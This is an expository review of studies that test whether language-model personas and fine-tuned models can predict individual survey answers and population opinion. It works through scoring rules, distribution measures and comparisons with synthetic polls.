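The last column is the best evidence from any study for rich personas, because the Brier score is strictly proper. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues asked the model for a probability for each answer option. They used the sample's own answer distribution as the baseline, so the skill of 28 percent has to come from telling people apart. The probabilities were also close to calibrated, with a reliability term of at most 0.0014. However, the Brier score ignores the order of the options, and 80 of the 150 GSS items have ordered options.

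Changing the model from GPT-4o to Opus 5.5 raised accuracy by 3.5 to 4.5 points for every kind of persona, a clearer gain from newer models than other comparisons have found. The demographic personas improved about as much as the rich ones, so the better model didn't widen the gap between them.

Shorter interviews might do nearly as well. When the researchers deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. Replacing the full transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy to 68.7 percent, so the way people phrased their answers contributed little.

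Outsiders can't repeat the interview analysis, because Park and colleagues have not released the transcripts. Three of them later co-founded the simulation company Simile, but they had already designed the study and collected the data.

### Facts are easier than attitudes

An interview about someone's life can contain the answer to a survey question. Park and colleagues compared all 54,694 pairings of GSS and interview questions and removed 27 GSS items that overlapped. Even so, Opus 5.5 labelled the transcripts of 200 participants as stating the answers to 10.5 percent of a person's remaining items and implying the answers to another 31 percent. For example, one participant mentioned being on disability for about 17 years, which answers a question about having a supervisor at work.

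The next table gives accuracy in percent for different kinds of GSS items.

| Items | Demographics | Interview | Other answers | Both | Retest | Interview states or implies the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and votes (67) | 62 | 67 | 69 | 71 | 78 | 26 |
| Social and moral attitudes (30) | 61 | 65 | 68 | 69 | 79 | 24 |
| Self-descriptions, such as health and happiness (18) | 45 | 66 | 62 | 68 | 76 | 72 |
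| Facts and behaviour (35) | 65 | 80 | 76 | 81 | 85 | 70 |

Interviews raised accuracy by 15 points on facts and 21 on self-descriptions, but by only 4 or 5 on attitudes. The 53 items about facts and self-descriptions make up about a third of the test but accounted for about two-thirds of the overall gain. A person's other survey answers predicted their attitudes better than a two-hour interview did.

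Accuracy was 5 points higher with interviews than with demographics even on items whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied. Park and colleagues don't know why. A transcript may contain many weak hints that a labelling model doesn't label as evidence.

The headline correlation for personality overstates how well the personas predict differences between people. With both interview and survey answers, the simulated scores on five personality traits had a correlation of 0.86 with the real ones, but this compares the five traits within one person. Most people's profiles have a similar shape, so even demographic personas reached 0.73. When people were compared on the same trait, the correlation for interviews was 0.56, against 0.86 for a retest. The average error on a five-point scale was 0.65 points for demographics, the same as for predicting the sample mean, and 0.47 with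 interviews and survey answers.

Rich personas did not improve accuracy in the economic games. Their average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for demographics and 0.28 for predicting each game's average choice for everyone. Opus 5.5 found a basis in the interview for inferring a person's choice in only 5.5 percent of cases. The GSS test used the same people, transcripts and model, so these are unlikely to explain the poor result.

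### Nineteen new studies

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested rich personas on subjects less closely related to the information they contained. It reports 19 preregistered studies with participants from Twin-2K-500 and their digital twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes in total, on subjects such as luxury goods, hiring algorithms, online privacy and storytelling.

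The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged 0.197 across outcomes. It was positive for 157 of them, so the twins captured some differences between people, but a correlation of 0.197 allows a skill of only about 4 percent on squared error. The twins' accuracy, which gave partial credit for close answers, was not significantly higher than the accuracy of predictions from 14 demographic facts.

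Partial-credit accuracy can hide an improvement. For the outcome "lack of control", the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. When most answers lie close together, a prediction near the average earns almost full credit. A proper score for probabilities would have shown more clearly how much the record improved the predictions, but Peng and colleagues reported only single predicted answers.

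They also trained XGBoost, a conventional method that combines many decision trees, on the same records and other participants' answers for each outcome. It needed about 180 participants to match the twins' correlation, and even with 650 its correlation stayed below 0.29. With demographics alone it never exceeded 0.18. The twins' low correlation is therefore not due only to the language model, since the records probably contained little information about these outcomes.

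Their contents make this plausible. Of the 500 questions, 279 came from personality tests and 85 from tests of cognitive ability, while others covered economic preferences, biases in judgement and product purchases. The twins' correlations were higher for personality measures than for political outcomes. The records included party and ideology, but no set of questions about particular policies.

The later version of the study, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, groups the twins' errors into five distortions. The twins' answers stayed too close to those the model gives without a persona. They followed demographic stereotypes. They were more accurate for people with more education and income. They leaned towards certain views, including favourable views of technology. They were also more rational and better informed than real people's answers.

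Park and colleagues looked for the same distortions in their own data. With demographic personas, Opus 5.5 gave the same GSS answer as it did without a persona 75 percent of the time, and matched the person's own answer 61 percent of the time. With interviews and surveys, it matched the no-persona answer 64 percent of the time and the person's own answer 73 percent of the time. The accuracy gap between education groups also shrank, from 6.9 to 2.7 points, but excess rationality in the economic games did not.

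### Twins from existing panels

Two groups used existing panels to avoid the cost of new interviews or questionnaires. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel. Each twin had 38 demographic facts and up to 728 other answers, and three open models predicted 183 further answers from the same survey year.

With Qwen 3, the correlation rose from 0.265 with demographics to 0.504 with the full record, and to 0.590 when the model also reasoned before answering. The last figure is about three times the correlation in the 19-study test, and the model is small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

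The difference between the targets explains much of this. Kinzinger and Hartmann split the questions at random, so a question about someone's job or home could be a target while related ones stayed in the persona. About two-thirds of the targets concerned migration, housing, employment or income, and only seven concerned attitudes, values or personality. Facts about a household are more closely related to one another than, say, someone's personality is to their opinion of a hiring algorithm. The result is therefore good evidence that this approach can fill gaps in a customer database, but much weaker evidence that it can predict opinions.

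Jia and colleagues built their Dutch personas from information collected before 2023 and predicted answers from 2023 onwards. In their larger test, they built the personas from one-off surveys and predicted answers to the panel's recurring questionnaires, so the persona didn't contain the person's earlier answer to the same question.

GPT-5.4 predicted 50.7 percent of answers exactly from 34 background facts about each person, and 52.1 percent from a written profile of the person's earlier answers. Adding the earlier answers most similar to the questions in each prompt raised this to 53.1 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash improved by about the same amount.

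Jia and colleagues conclude that personas work best in stable domains. Simulated and real answer distributions were closest for family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity. They were furthest apart for personality and for social integration and leisure. Comparing distributions doesn't show that the model predicted individuals' politics or religion better.

They also found more exact matches on questions that most people answer alike, and for people with common patterns of answers. Any sensible forecast does well in those cases, even one that gives everybody the most common answer, so the finding shows where predictions are most likely to be right but not where a persona improves them most.

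### Why an earlier answer helps

The next table compares the gains over demographics. Each row uses one model, and the two kinds of accuracy are not comparable.

| Test | What the model predicted | Measure | Demographics (%) | Rich persona (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, Opus 5.5 | GSS answers from an interview and other GSS answers | Exact match | 60.4 | 72.8 |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann, Qwen 3 without reasoning | Answers from the same survey year | Partial credit | 70.6 | 76.2 |
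| Jia and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Later answers to different questionnaires | Exact match | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| Peng and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Outcomes of new studies | Partial credit | 74.6 | 74.8 |

The gains were larger where the persona and the target came from the same survey. The order of the gains is only suggestive, because the models differ and accuracy is not a strictly proper score. But Park and colleagues found a gain of 12 points with GPT-4o too, so a stronger model is unlikely to explain their result.

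The relevance of earlier answers matters more than their number. An answer with a correlation of 0.4 with the target explains 0.4² = 16 percent of its variance. An answer with a correlation of 0.05 explains 0.25 percent, so it takes 64 such answers, all uncorrelated with one another, to explain as much. Similar answers also overlap in what they explain. Two answers that each have a correlation of 0.4 with the target and 0.6 with each other together explain only 2 × 0.16 / 1.6 = 20 percent.

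In Park and colleagues' sample, the average absolute correlation between two ordered GSS items was 0.12, so an answer picked at random is typically of very little use for predicting another. The useful information is in the few answers closely related to the one being predicted. Their survey personas left out only the questions the model was answering at that moment, so the model could use a person's confidence in other institutions to predict their confidence in banks.

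This is also the simplest case of predicting one attitude from others, and a language model has the practical advantage of not needing anyone's answer to the target item. Park and colleagues trained decision trees on other participants' answers to each GSS item. The trees were right 57.6 percent of the time with 25 such answers and 69.8 percent with 200. Opus 5.5 got 69.3 percent from answers to other survey items alone. It can use what it has learned about how opinions go together, whereas the trees have to estimate those links from the data.

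The model can also overestimate how strongly people's answers are correlated. With interviews and surveys in the persona, the average correlation between simulated answers was 0.21, compared with 0.12 among real people. Some exaggeration is normal because predictions contain less random noise than people's answers. The decision trees' predictions were 1.45 times as strongly correlated as the human answers, compared with 1.74 times for Opus 5.5. Predictions are likely to be wrong on issues where a person disagrees with their usual political side.

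### Choosing what to include

If relevance is what matters, a few well-chosen answers should do as well as a long record. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Hwang and colleagues in which a persona with the three past opinions most similar to the target question did about as well as one with demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions.

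Kinzinger and Hartmann instead ranked the questions by how evenly people's answers were spread, reasoning that a question everybody answers alike can't distinguish between people. Adding questions in this order worked no better than adding them at random. An answer can separate people well and still be unrelated to the target. They did not test ranking the questions by relevance.

More answers helped in their data, but with diminishing returns. Going from three-quarters of the record to all of it raised the correlation by less than 0.01 on average. For Gemma 4 with reasoning and the raw record, the correlation fell from 0.542 to 0.502. Irrelevant details may also make performance worse. In other research that Fröhling and colleagues cite, adding details such as a favourite colour to a persona lowered performance on tasks with correct answers by up to 30 percentage points.

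Fröhling and colleagues designed a direct comparison of methods for choosing which facts go into a persona, with 20 target questions in each of four surveys from the United States and Germany. Some methods pick facts statistically associated with the target question in the survey data, and others ask a language model to choose. The researchers hypothesize that personas help most on questions that divide people. If nearly everyone gives the same answer, the model's default is usually right, and extra facts can only pull it away from that answer. This hypothesis is compatible with Jia and colleagues' finding that accuracy is highest on questions with little disagreement, because high accuracy leaves little for a persona to improve.

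The format of the record seems to matter less than its content, and results differ on which format is best. Peng and colleagues found no significant difference between the full record and a summary a tenth as long. Kinzinger and Hartmann got higher accuracy from the original questions and answers than from a summary, although the summary often gave higher correlations when the record was short.

### Personality scores and value personas

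Broad traits are easier to collect than hundreds of answers, and they might help predict answers to many questions. Stojanov (2026), in *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?*, tested this with 177 people who had completed a questionnaire on 91 psychological constructs. GPT-4o answered as each person, first with only their demographics and then with their Big Five personality scores as well. Adding the scores brought the variation in the simulated answers much closer to that in the human answers, but made each person's simulated answers only slightly more similar to their real ones. The typical error shrank mainly when Stojanov averaged several replies for each person, which suggests that random variation between replies had hidden some of the information. Stojanov measured distances and correlations but did not score probabilities.

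In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) used people's values instead. They started from the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places societies on two dimensions, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. The World Values Survey items behind the map cover subjects such as religion, authority and family.

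Abels and colleagues used a language model to turn each of a respondent's answers to these items into a short description. To give an invented example, the highest rating for the importance of religion might become "Religion guides this person's daily decisions." Together, the descriptions formed the persona. The researchers gave the persona to another model, read the probabilities it assigned to the answer options for a different survey question, and averaged them over respondents from the same country.

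The study compared the predicted and real average answers in ten countries. For most combinations of model and country, value personas had smaller errors than demographic personas or an instruction to answer as a typical person from the country. The gains were largest for countries that are probably rare in the training data, such as Ghana. Naming the country helped demographic personas a lot but value personas only a little, so the values already contained much of the information that the country's name provides. Written descriptions also worked better than showing the model the original questions and answers.

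All of these results are for countries, and Abels and colleagues warn that their gains do not imply accurate predictions for individuals. Each persona came from a real respondent, so the same forecasts could be compared with that person's answers. This would be worth doing because many of the target questions were closer in subject to the value items than to age or education.

The study also included a correction for forecasts that are too certain. Raising the temperature T spreads out the probabilities but usually moves the average answer as well. Abels and colleagues therefore add a second factor:

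new p(k) ∝ p(k)^(1/T) × e^(βk)

They choose β to keep the forecast's mean unchanged. For example, a forecast of 0.01, 0.04, 0.15, 0.70 and 0.10 on a five-point scale has a mean of 3.84. A temperature of 2 alone would lower the mean to 3.58. Adding a β of about 0.25 restores it to 3.84 and makes the forecast roughly 0.03, 0.07, 0.18, 0.49 and 0.24. They set the temperature for each question using human answers to the other questions, and the corrected forecasts matched the spread of human answers much better.

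For individuals, this correction could improve the log-loss or ranked probability score of an overconfident forecast. It leaves each person's predicted mean unchanged, so it can't reduce the squared error of that mean or change how people rank by it.

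## Does training on survey answers improve the forecasts?

Training a language model on survey answers usually brings its forecasts closer to how groups of people answer. It can also improve predictions for individuals if the training data include other people's answers to the same item, or other answers from the same person. There is little evidence that it improves individual predictions when both the people and the items are new.

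### What the training rewards

The most common objective is log-loss, which Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) used to train their Socrates models in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. Each training example is a persona, a question and the answer that person gave, and training adjusts the model to lower the average of −ln p(recorded answer). If the receptionist chose "Not much" and the model gave that option a probability of 0.35, the loss is 1.05, and the adjustment makes "Not much" slightly more probable for similar personas. Examples where people with similar personas chose other options pull the probabilities back. Log-loss is strictly proper, so the best forecast for all these people is their true mix of answers. But with too few examples or too many passes through them, the model starts to memorise individual answers and becomes overconfident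 about everyone else.

A model can also be trained on the share of a group that gave each answer. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a group's real answer distribution to the model's forecast. If the persona contains only the group's name, this method and training on the members' individual answers have the same best forecast, because their losses differ only by a constant.

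Group shares contain less information than individual records, though. Suppose the four combinations of sex and region are equally common, and half of women, half of men, half of Southerners and half of other Americans agree with a statement. Each combination could be evenly split, or all Southern women and all men outside the South could agree while nobody else does. Individual records would distinguish these cases.

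Training on one answer at a time also doesn't teach a model which answers belong to the same person. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts the right numbers of satisfied people and happy people but not which people are both. The paper therefore trains a second model on complete questionnaires in random question order, so that it learns to predict each answer from the person's previous ones. The method then reweights whole simulated questionnaires until the answer shares match those from a model trained on single answers.

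Kolluri and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply over another. They paired each person's real answer with a different answer that someone else gave to the same question. If t(k) is the share of people with this persona who choose option k, and f(k) is the share of everyone who does, the ideal result of this training is

new p(k) ∝ old p(k) × [t(k) / f(k)]^(1/β)

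where β is a training setting. If the persona says nothing about the answer, t and f are equal and the forecast doesn't change, so a wrong average stays wrong. If the persona is informative and β is below 1, the training exaggerates its effect. Suppose 50 percent of everyone and 60 percent of a group agree, and the old forecast for the group was 50 percent. With β at 0.1, a common choice, the ideal new forecast is 98 percent. Training normally stops well before that point, but the result is still unsuitable as a probability.

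### New people, new items, or both

A tuned model can do well on one kind of new case and badly on another, so it matters what was missing from its training data.

| Person | Item | Practical example |
|---|---|---|
| New | Known | Predicting the rest of a sample from a pilot survey |
| Known | New | Predicting how panel members would answer an added question |
| New | New | Predicting the answers to a survey that nobody has taken |

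Here, a known person is someone whose other answers are in the training data. *Aplaud* (2026) defines its task as predicting a known person's answers to new items. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* includes a strict test of new items: GPT-4.1, trained on respondents from 2024 or 2025, answered questions written for 2026.

Filling in a missing answer in a survey file is easier than any of these tasks, because the file already contains that person's answers to other questions and other people's answers to that question.

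### Known people in the General Social Survey

Kim and Lee trained on the answers of 68,846 General Social Survey (GSS) respondents to 3,699 items between 1972 and 2021. They left the language model, Alpaca-7B, unchanged and used it only to turn each question's wording into a list of 50 numbers. They trained a second list of 50 numbers for each respondent, a third for each survey year, and a small network that combines the three lists into a probability that the respondent agrees. Each respondent's list is learned from that person's other answers, so the method can't make predictions for someone who has answered no questions.

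They measured success by AUC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen "yes" above a randomly chosen "no". Chance is 0.5.

| Missing answers | AUC |
|---|---|
| Individual answers to items asked that year | 0.868 |
| All answers to an item in one year | 0.862 |
| All answers to an item in every year | 0.701 |

These figures overstate how well the model distinguishes people, because some items get far more "yes" answers than others. When Kim and Lee randomly exchanged the respondents' numbers in the test of unasked years, AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.720. The model kept about 60 percent of its advantage over chance even with the wrong person's numbers. AUC also doesn't measure whether the probabilities are calibrated.

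For never-asked items, training had no clear advantage over prompting. On the 2018 survey, Kim and Lee's model predicted 67.2 percent of these answers correctly. Untuned GPT-4o got 70.3 percent when the prompt contained the person's answers to the ten items most correlated with the target. But finding those ten items requires answers to the target, which a researcher with a new question doesn't have. The choice of language model mattered more on this task than on the others. AUC was 0.573 with the small model RoBERTa-large and 0.661 with GPT-J-6B.

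### Does the model learn about groups or recognise people?

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) found that testing a model on people whose ratings it was trained on can make demographics look more useful than they are. They trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings that 2,614 people gave to short texts. The ratings covered qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and sentiment, mostly on five-point scales. The model received the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the text with an arbitrary number identifying the rater.

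When the test contained new texts but known raters, adding demographics improved the predictions. Adding each rater's identifying number improved them much more, and adding both was no better than adding the number alone. When the raters were new, adding demographics or the number improved the predictions negligibly, if at all, compared with using the text alone.

To find out why, Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters seen in training who had a unique combination of demographics with those whose combination was common. The gains were largest for the unique combinations and inconsistent for the common ones. The model had mostly used demographics to recognise individual raters whose habits it had already learned. Opinion surveys carry the same risk if a researcher splits the answers at random between training and test data, because detailed personas identify people almost as well as an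 ID number does. Putting all of a person's answers in either the training or the test data prevents this.

### From new participants to new studies

Kolluri and colleagues kept several of these tests separate. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 US social science experiments. The personas contain only demographics. Accuracy gives partial credit for close answers, and distance is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real answers to a question in one experimental condition. These are the results for LLaMA3-8B before and after training with log-loss:

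| What was new in the test | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental conditions | 71.0 | 74.2 | 0.219 | 0.077 |
| Questions within a study | 71.7 | 71.7 | 0.224 | 0.125 |
| Whole studies | 70.3 | 69.1 | 0.219 | 0.153 |

Training brought the predicted distribution of answers closer to the real one in every test, but it improved individual accuracy only when the model had already seen answers to the same questions under other conditions. New participants were also easier to predict when the model had trained on other participants in the same study. Training with DPO on a tenth of the participants raised accuracy for the rest from 71 to 75 percent, and adding more participants helped little.

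On new studies, the larger Socrates model, based on Qwen2.5-14B, lost 3.4 points of accuracy with log-loss training and gained 1.1 with DPO. Part of the drop may come from the accuracy measure. Like expected distance, it favours always giving the same central answer over drawing replies at random from the correct distribution, as Kolluri and colleagues also note.

Drawing replies at random from a model's forecasts also lowers their correlation with people's answers, which makes Ahn and colleagues' finding that tuned models recover less person-specific signal harder to interpret. If the means of a set of correct forecasts explain 10 percent of the variance in people's answers, single replies drawn from those forecasts explain only 1 percent. A model can hardly reproduce the full spread of human answers from demographics without this randomness. Scoring the tuned model's probabilities with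 log-loss would avoid the problem. Kolluri and colleagues already train with log-loss, but their main results report only accuracy and distance. Kim and Lee's individual-level results use AUC, accuracy and a related classification score.

### Matching groups and countries

Suh and colleagues trained language models on 3,229 American Trends Panel questions, using the answer distributions of 22 groups such as Southerners or college graduates. They tested the models on panel questions about other topics and on 133 GSS questions. Llama-3-70B's average distance from the groups' real answers fell from 0.138 to 0.094 on the panel questions and from 0.160 to 0.096 on the GSS questions. Two samples of real people differ by about 0.03, so training removed 41 percent of the avoidable error on the panel questions and 50 percent on the GSS questions.

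The improvement carried over to groups outside the training data. Training Llama-2-7B removed an average of 45 percent of the avoidable error for four age groups, even though the training data included no age groups, and 47 percent for the groups it did include. The model also learned that people with similar levels of education tend to answer alike. Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much training data to reduce its distance on the panel questions from 0.096 to 0.07.

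Some of this improvement could come from learning how Americans in general answer surveys. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured that effect for countries. They trained models on World Values Survey results from 46 countries, then repeated each test with a randomly chosen wrong country in the prompt. The table shows the similarity between predicted and real distributions for Llama3-8B-Instruct, where 1 is a perfect match.

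| Test | Before training | After training, wrong country | After training, right country |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries (new), known items | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Known countries, new items | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| African countries (new), new items | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |

When the prompt named the wrong country, between 76 and 89 percent of Llama3-8B-Instruct's improvement remained, so most of what it learned was how people answer such items in general. The base version of the model started much closer to the human answers and improved less on average, and about half of that average gain remained with the wrong country. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, new items were harder to predict than new countries, and naming the right country helped less on new items.

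Neither study used individual answers, so neither shows whether training improves predictions for a particular person.

### Comparison with ordinary statistical models

When answers to the same item are available, much simpler methods do nearly as well. Kim and Lee compared their language model with matrix factorisation, which learns a short list of numbers for each person and each item and ignores the wording of the questions. For individual missing answers, matrix factorisation had an AUC of 0.856 and the language model 0.868. For years in which an item wasn't asked, the paper's main comparison gives 0.807 for matrix factorisation and 0.862 for the language model, while another passage gives 0.728 and 0.829. The language model scored higher in both, but the size of its lead is unclear.

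The simple methods also did well at estimating past public opinion. A regression that fits a trend to an item's earlier results had an average error of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for Kim and Lee's language model. But the regression needs results from at least two survey years, and 60 percent of GSS questions appear only once. The language model can make predictions for items with a single year of training data, though its average error on them was 5.1 points.

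Ordinary matrix factorisation and regression have nothing to learn from when an item has no past answers. The language model can still make predictions for these items, but its errors are much larger. Kim and Lee's estimates of public opinion were within 5 percentage points of the real figure for 74 percent of years in which an item was not asked, but for only 17.5 percent of items that were never asked. These never-asked items were often related to others in the survey, so a new topic could be even harder to predict.

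Even for new items, language models can be compared with simpler methods. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) tested Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT 5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small against baselines that use only the similarity in meaning between questions, and the language models did not always do better. If someone's answer to a similar question predicts their answer to the new one just as well, a long persona and a large model add little.

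### Correcting estimates with a small human sample

A researcher with a limited number of human answers can use them to train the model or to correct its estimates afterwards. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) compared the two uses on three US survey questions: how many calories people ate in a day, whether they lived better than their parents had at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. They tried two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning with small models, and used 100 human answers for the correction.

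Their method extends the prediction-powered inference that Wei and Zhu used, by adding a weight λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = λ × average prediction in the large file + average of (answer − λ × prediction) among the people surveyed

The estimate is just the average of the human answers when λ is 0, and it matches the formula from the start of this reference when λ is 1. The method sets λ to the value that makes the estimate most precise.

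Without correction, the estimated averages were wrong by 35 to 86 percent, depending on the method. With correction, the average error was 2.8 to 5.4 percent. Most of that improvement came from the 100 interviews, because the best values of λ averaged only 0.15, 0.30 and 0.05 for the three questions. The model improved precision by about as much as one to seven additional interviews would, on average. Giving the predictions full weight made the estimates less precise than ignoring the model, equivalent to losing 32 to 43 of the 100 interviews.

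The average error was slightly lower with fine-tuning than with prompting, at 2.8 and 3.5 percent compared with 4.3 and 5.4. Krsteski and colleagues then divided 1,000 human answers about diet between fine-tuning and the correction. The error was lowest when they used 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for the correction. The same answers can't be used for both, because a model's errors are misleadingly small on answers it was trained on.

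The correction applies to population estimates and doesn't improve individual forecasts. On the diet question, the best fine-tuned model's typical error for one person was 815 calories, against an average intake of 1,766. Personas based on a person's earlier answers had a larger individual error, 1,418 calories, but gave the biggest gain in precision, 14 percent. An error that is the same in every prediction doesn't reduce this gain, which depends mainly on how much of the variation in people's intake the predictions explain. Here they explained roughly 12 percent of the variance.

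Shifting everyone's prediction by the same amount can make some predictions worse. When Krsteski and colleagues applied the overall correction to subgroups, the error in men's average intake fell from 13.9 to 8.7 percent, but the error in women's rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent.

A human sample can improve individual forecasts only if it is used to correct the probabilities themselves, for example by shrinking them towards the population distribution. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) corrects predicted answer shares with two adjustable numbers, a temperature that makes the shares more or less extreme and a penalty that lowers the share of non-answers. A researcher could fit the same two numbers to individual answers using log-loss, and a small sample may be enough because there are only two numbers to fit.

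## How can a model match the population and still misjudge the person?

A population estimate gives only the share of people who chose each answer, so it can be exactly right even if the model assigns those answers to the wrong people. Synthetic samples often get the population shares wrong too. Their simulated people also tend to be too alike, and each simulated person's opinions are more consistent with one another than a real person's are.

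### A 60–40 item

Suppose 60 percent of people answer yes to a question and 40 percent answer no. A model given these shares but no information about individuals could answer yes for a random 60 percent of people and no for the rest. Its simulated population would match the real one exactly, but it would correctly predict only 60 percent of the yes answers and 40 percent of the no answers, for an overall accuracy of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent. Answering yes for everyone would raise accuracy to 60 percent but make the simulated population unanimous.

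| What the model does | Estimated share of "yes" (%) | Accuracy (%) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives random answers in the right shares | 60 | 52 | 0.96 |
| Answers yes for everyone | 100 | 60 | 0.80 |
| Forecasts 0.60 and 0.40 for everyone | 60 | 60 | 0.48 |
| Gives everyone's real answer | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Gives as many wrong answers as the shares allow | 60 | 20 | 1.60 |

The shared forecast does as well as possible without information about individuals. Drawing a random answer from it and treating that answer as certain doubles the Brier score, from 0.48 to 0.96. The score doubles in this way for any calibrated forecast, whatever the number of options.

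In the last row, the model predicts yes for all of the 40 percent of people who said no and for a third of those who said yes. Its population estimate is still perfect, so in this example a perfect match to the population can come with any accuracy from 20 to 100 percent.

How far a forecast could improve on 0.48 depends on why people's answers differ. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, by Wu and Xiao, points out that a 60 percent share of yes answers could reflect stable differences between people, or a 60 percent chance of yes within each person. A forecaster who knew enough about each person could score 0 in the first case, but nobody could beat 0.48 in the second. One answer per person can't distinguish the two, which is why the test-retest ceiling requires asking people the same question more than once.

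### Total variation, Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein

Researchers use three main measures to compare a simulated population with a real one. In these measures, p(k) is the share of simulated respondents who choose option k, and h(k) is the share of human respondents who choose it.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute gaps:

TV = ½ Σ |p(k) − h(k)|

It equals the smallest share of answers that would have to change to make the distributions match.

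The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint, m(k) = [p(k) + h(k)] / 2, and averages the two Kullback-Leibler divergences:

JSD = ½ Σ p(k) ln [p(k) / m(k)] + ½ Σ h(k) ln [h(k) / m(k)]

Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite even if the model never gives an answer that people do give, because the midpoint of the two distributions is above zero wherever either distribution is. Its maximum is ln 2, or 0.69, with natural logarithms. Some papers use base-2 logarithms, which make the maximum 1, so their figures are not directly comparable.

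The Wasserstein distance, for options one step apart, adds up the gaps between the cumulative shares P(k) and H(k):

W = Σ |P(k) − H(k)|, summed over k = 1 to K − 1

Only this measure uses the order of the options. Suppose 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25% of people choose options 1 to 5 on a five-point scale, and a model puts 10 of option 4's 40 percentage points elsewhere.

| Where the 10 points go | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | Wasserstein |
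|---|---|---|---|
| Option 5 | 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.10 |
| Option 1 | 0.10 | 0.017 | 0.30 |

The Jensen-Shannon figure also rises in the second row, but only because a change from 5 to 15 percent is proportionally larger than a change from 25 to 35. The distance between the options doesn't affect the figure.

None of these measures tests individual prediction, because shuffling the simulated answers among the respondents leaves the shares unchanged. In the 60–40 example, all three measures are zero for every row except "yes for everyone", even though accuracy in those rows ranges from 20 to 100 percent.

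Applying these measures to one person at a time doesn't solve the problem, because total variation, the Wasserstein distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence are all improper scores when used this way. Total variation becomes one minus the probability the model gave the person's answer, and the Wasserstein distance becomes the expected distance between the model's prediction and that answer.

Small samples also differ by chance. Two random samples of 100 people from the same 60–40 population differ by about 5.5 percentage points on average, so a simulated sample can't be expected to match a human sample more closely than a second human sample would.

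### Synthetic polls against real ones

In September 2026, Pew Research Center published a test by Chapekis and colleagues of whether AI-generated data from digital twins could duplicate the results of high-quality opinion polls. The synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), describes two patterns behind these errors: the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups, as in Chen and colleagues' tests, and they made some answers look nearly universal.

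Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) also found that models did substantially worse for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. This casts doubt on the hope that synthetic respondents could represent people pollsters struggle to reach. Reordering the same facts about respondents in the prompt could move the overall estimate by ten points or more.

The result of an upcoming election cannot be in a model's training data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covered 14 competitive races. For each state, the researchers drew 1,000 personas from a detailed model of the population, adjusted to match the 2024 election result and current party identification. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol for the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate, and finalized the forecasts five weeks before election day. They compared the forecasts with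 polling averages from the same date.

| | Synthetic samples | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The typical error is a root-mean-square error, whose square is the squared average lean plus the variance of the errors around it. Without the lean, the typical error would have been about 6.0 points for the synthetic samples and 5.1 for the polls, so most of the polls' advantage came from a smaller lean. Synthetic samples did not beat polls in 2026, but because all 14 races come from one election year, they are weak evidence about how large the difference would be in another year.

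The synthetic voters reproduced the direction of most demographic divides but made them too small, the opposite of what Pew found. The subject may explain part of this, because real groups already differ sharply in how they vote, which leaves less room for exaggeration than on most attitude questions. The largest errors were for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, for whom party identification and past votes help least.

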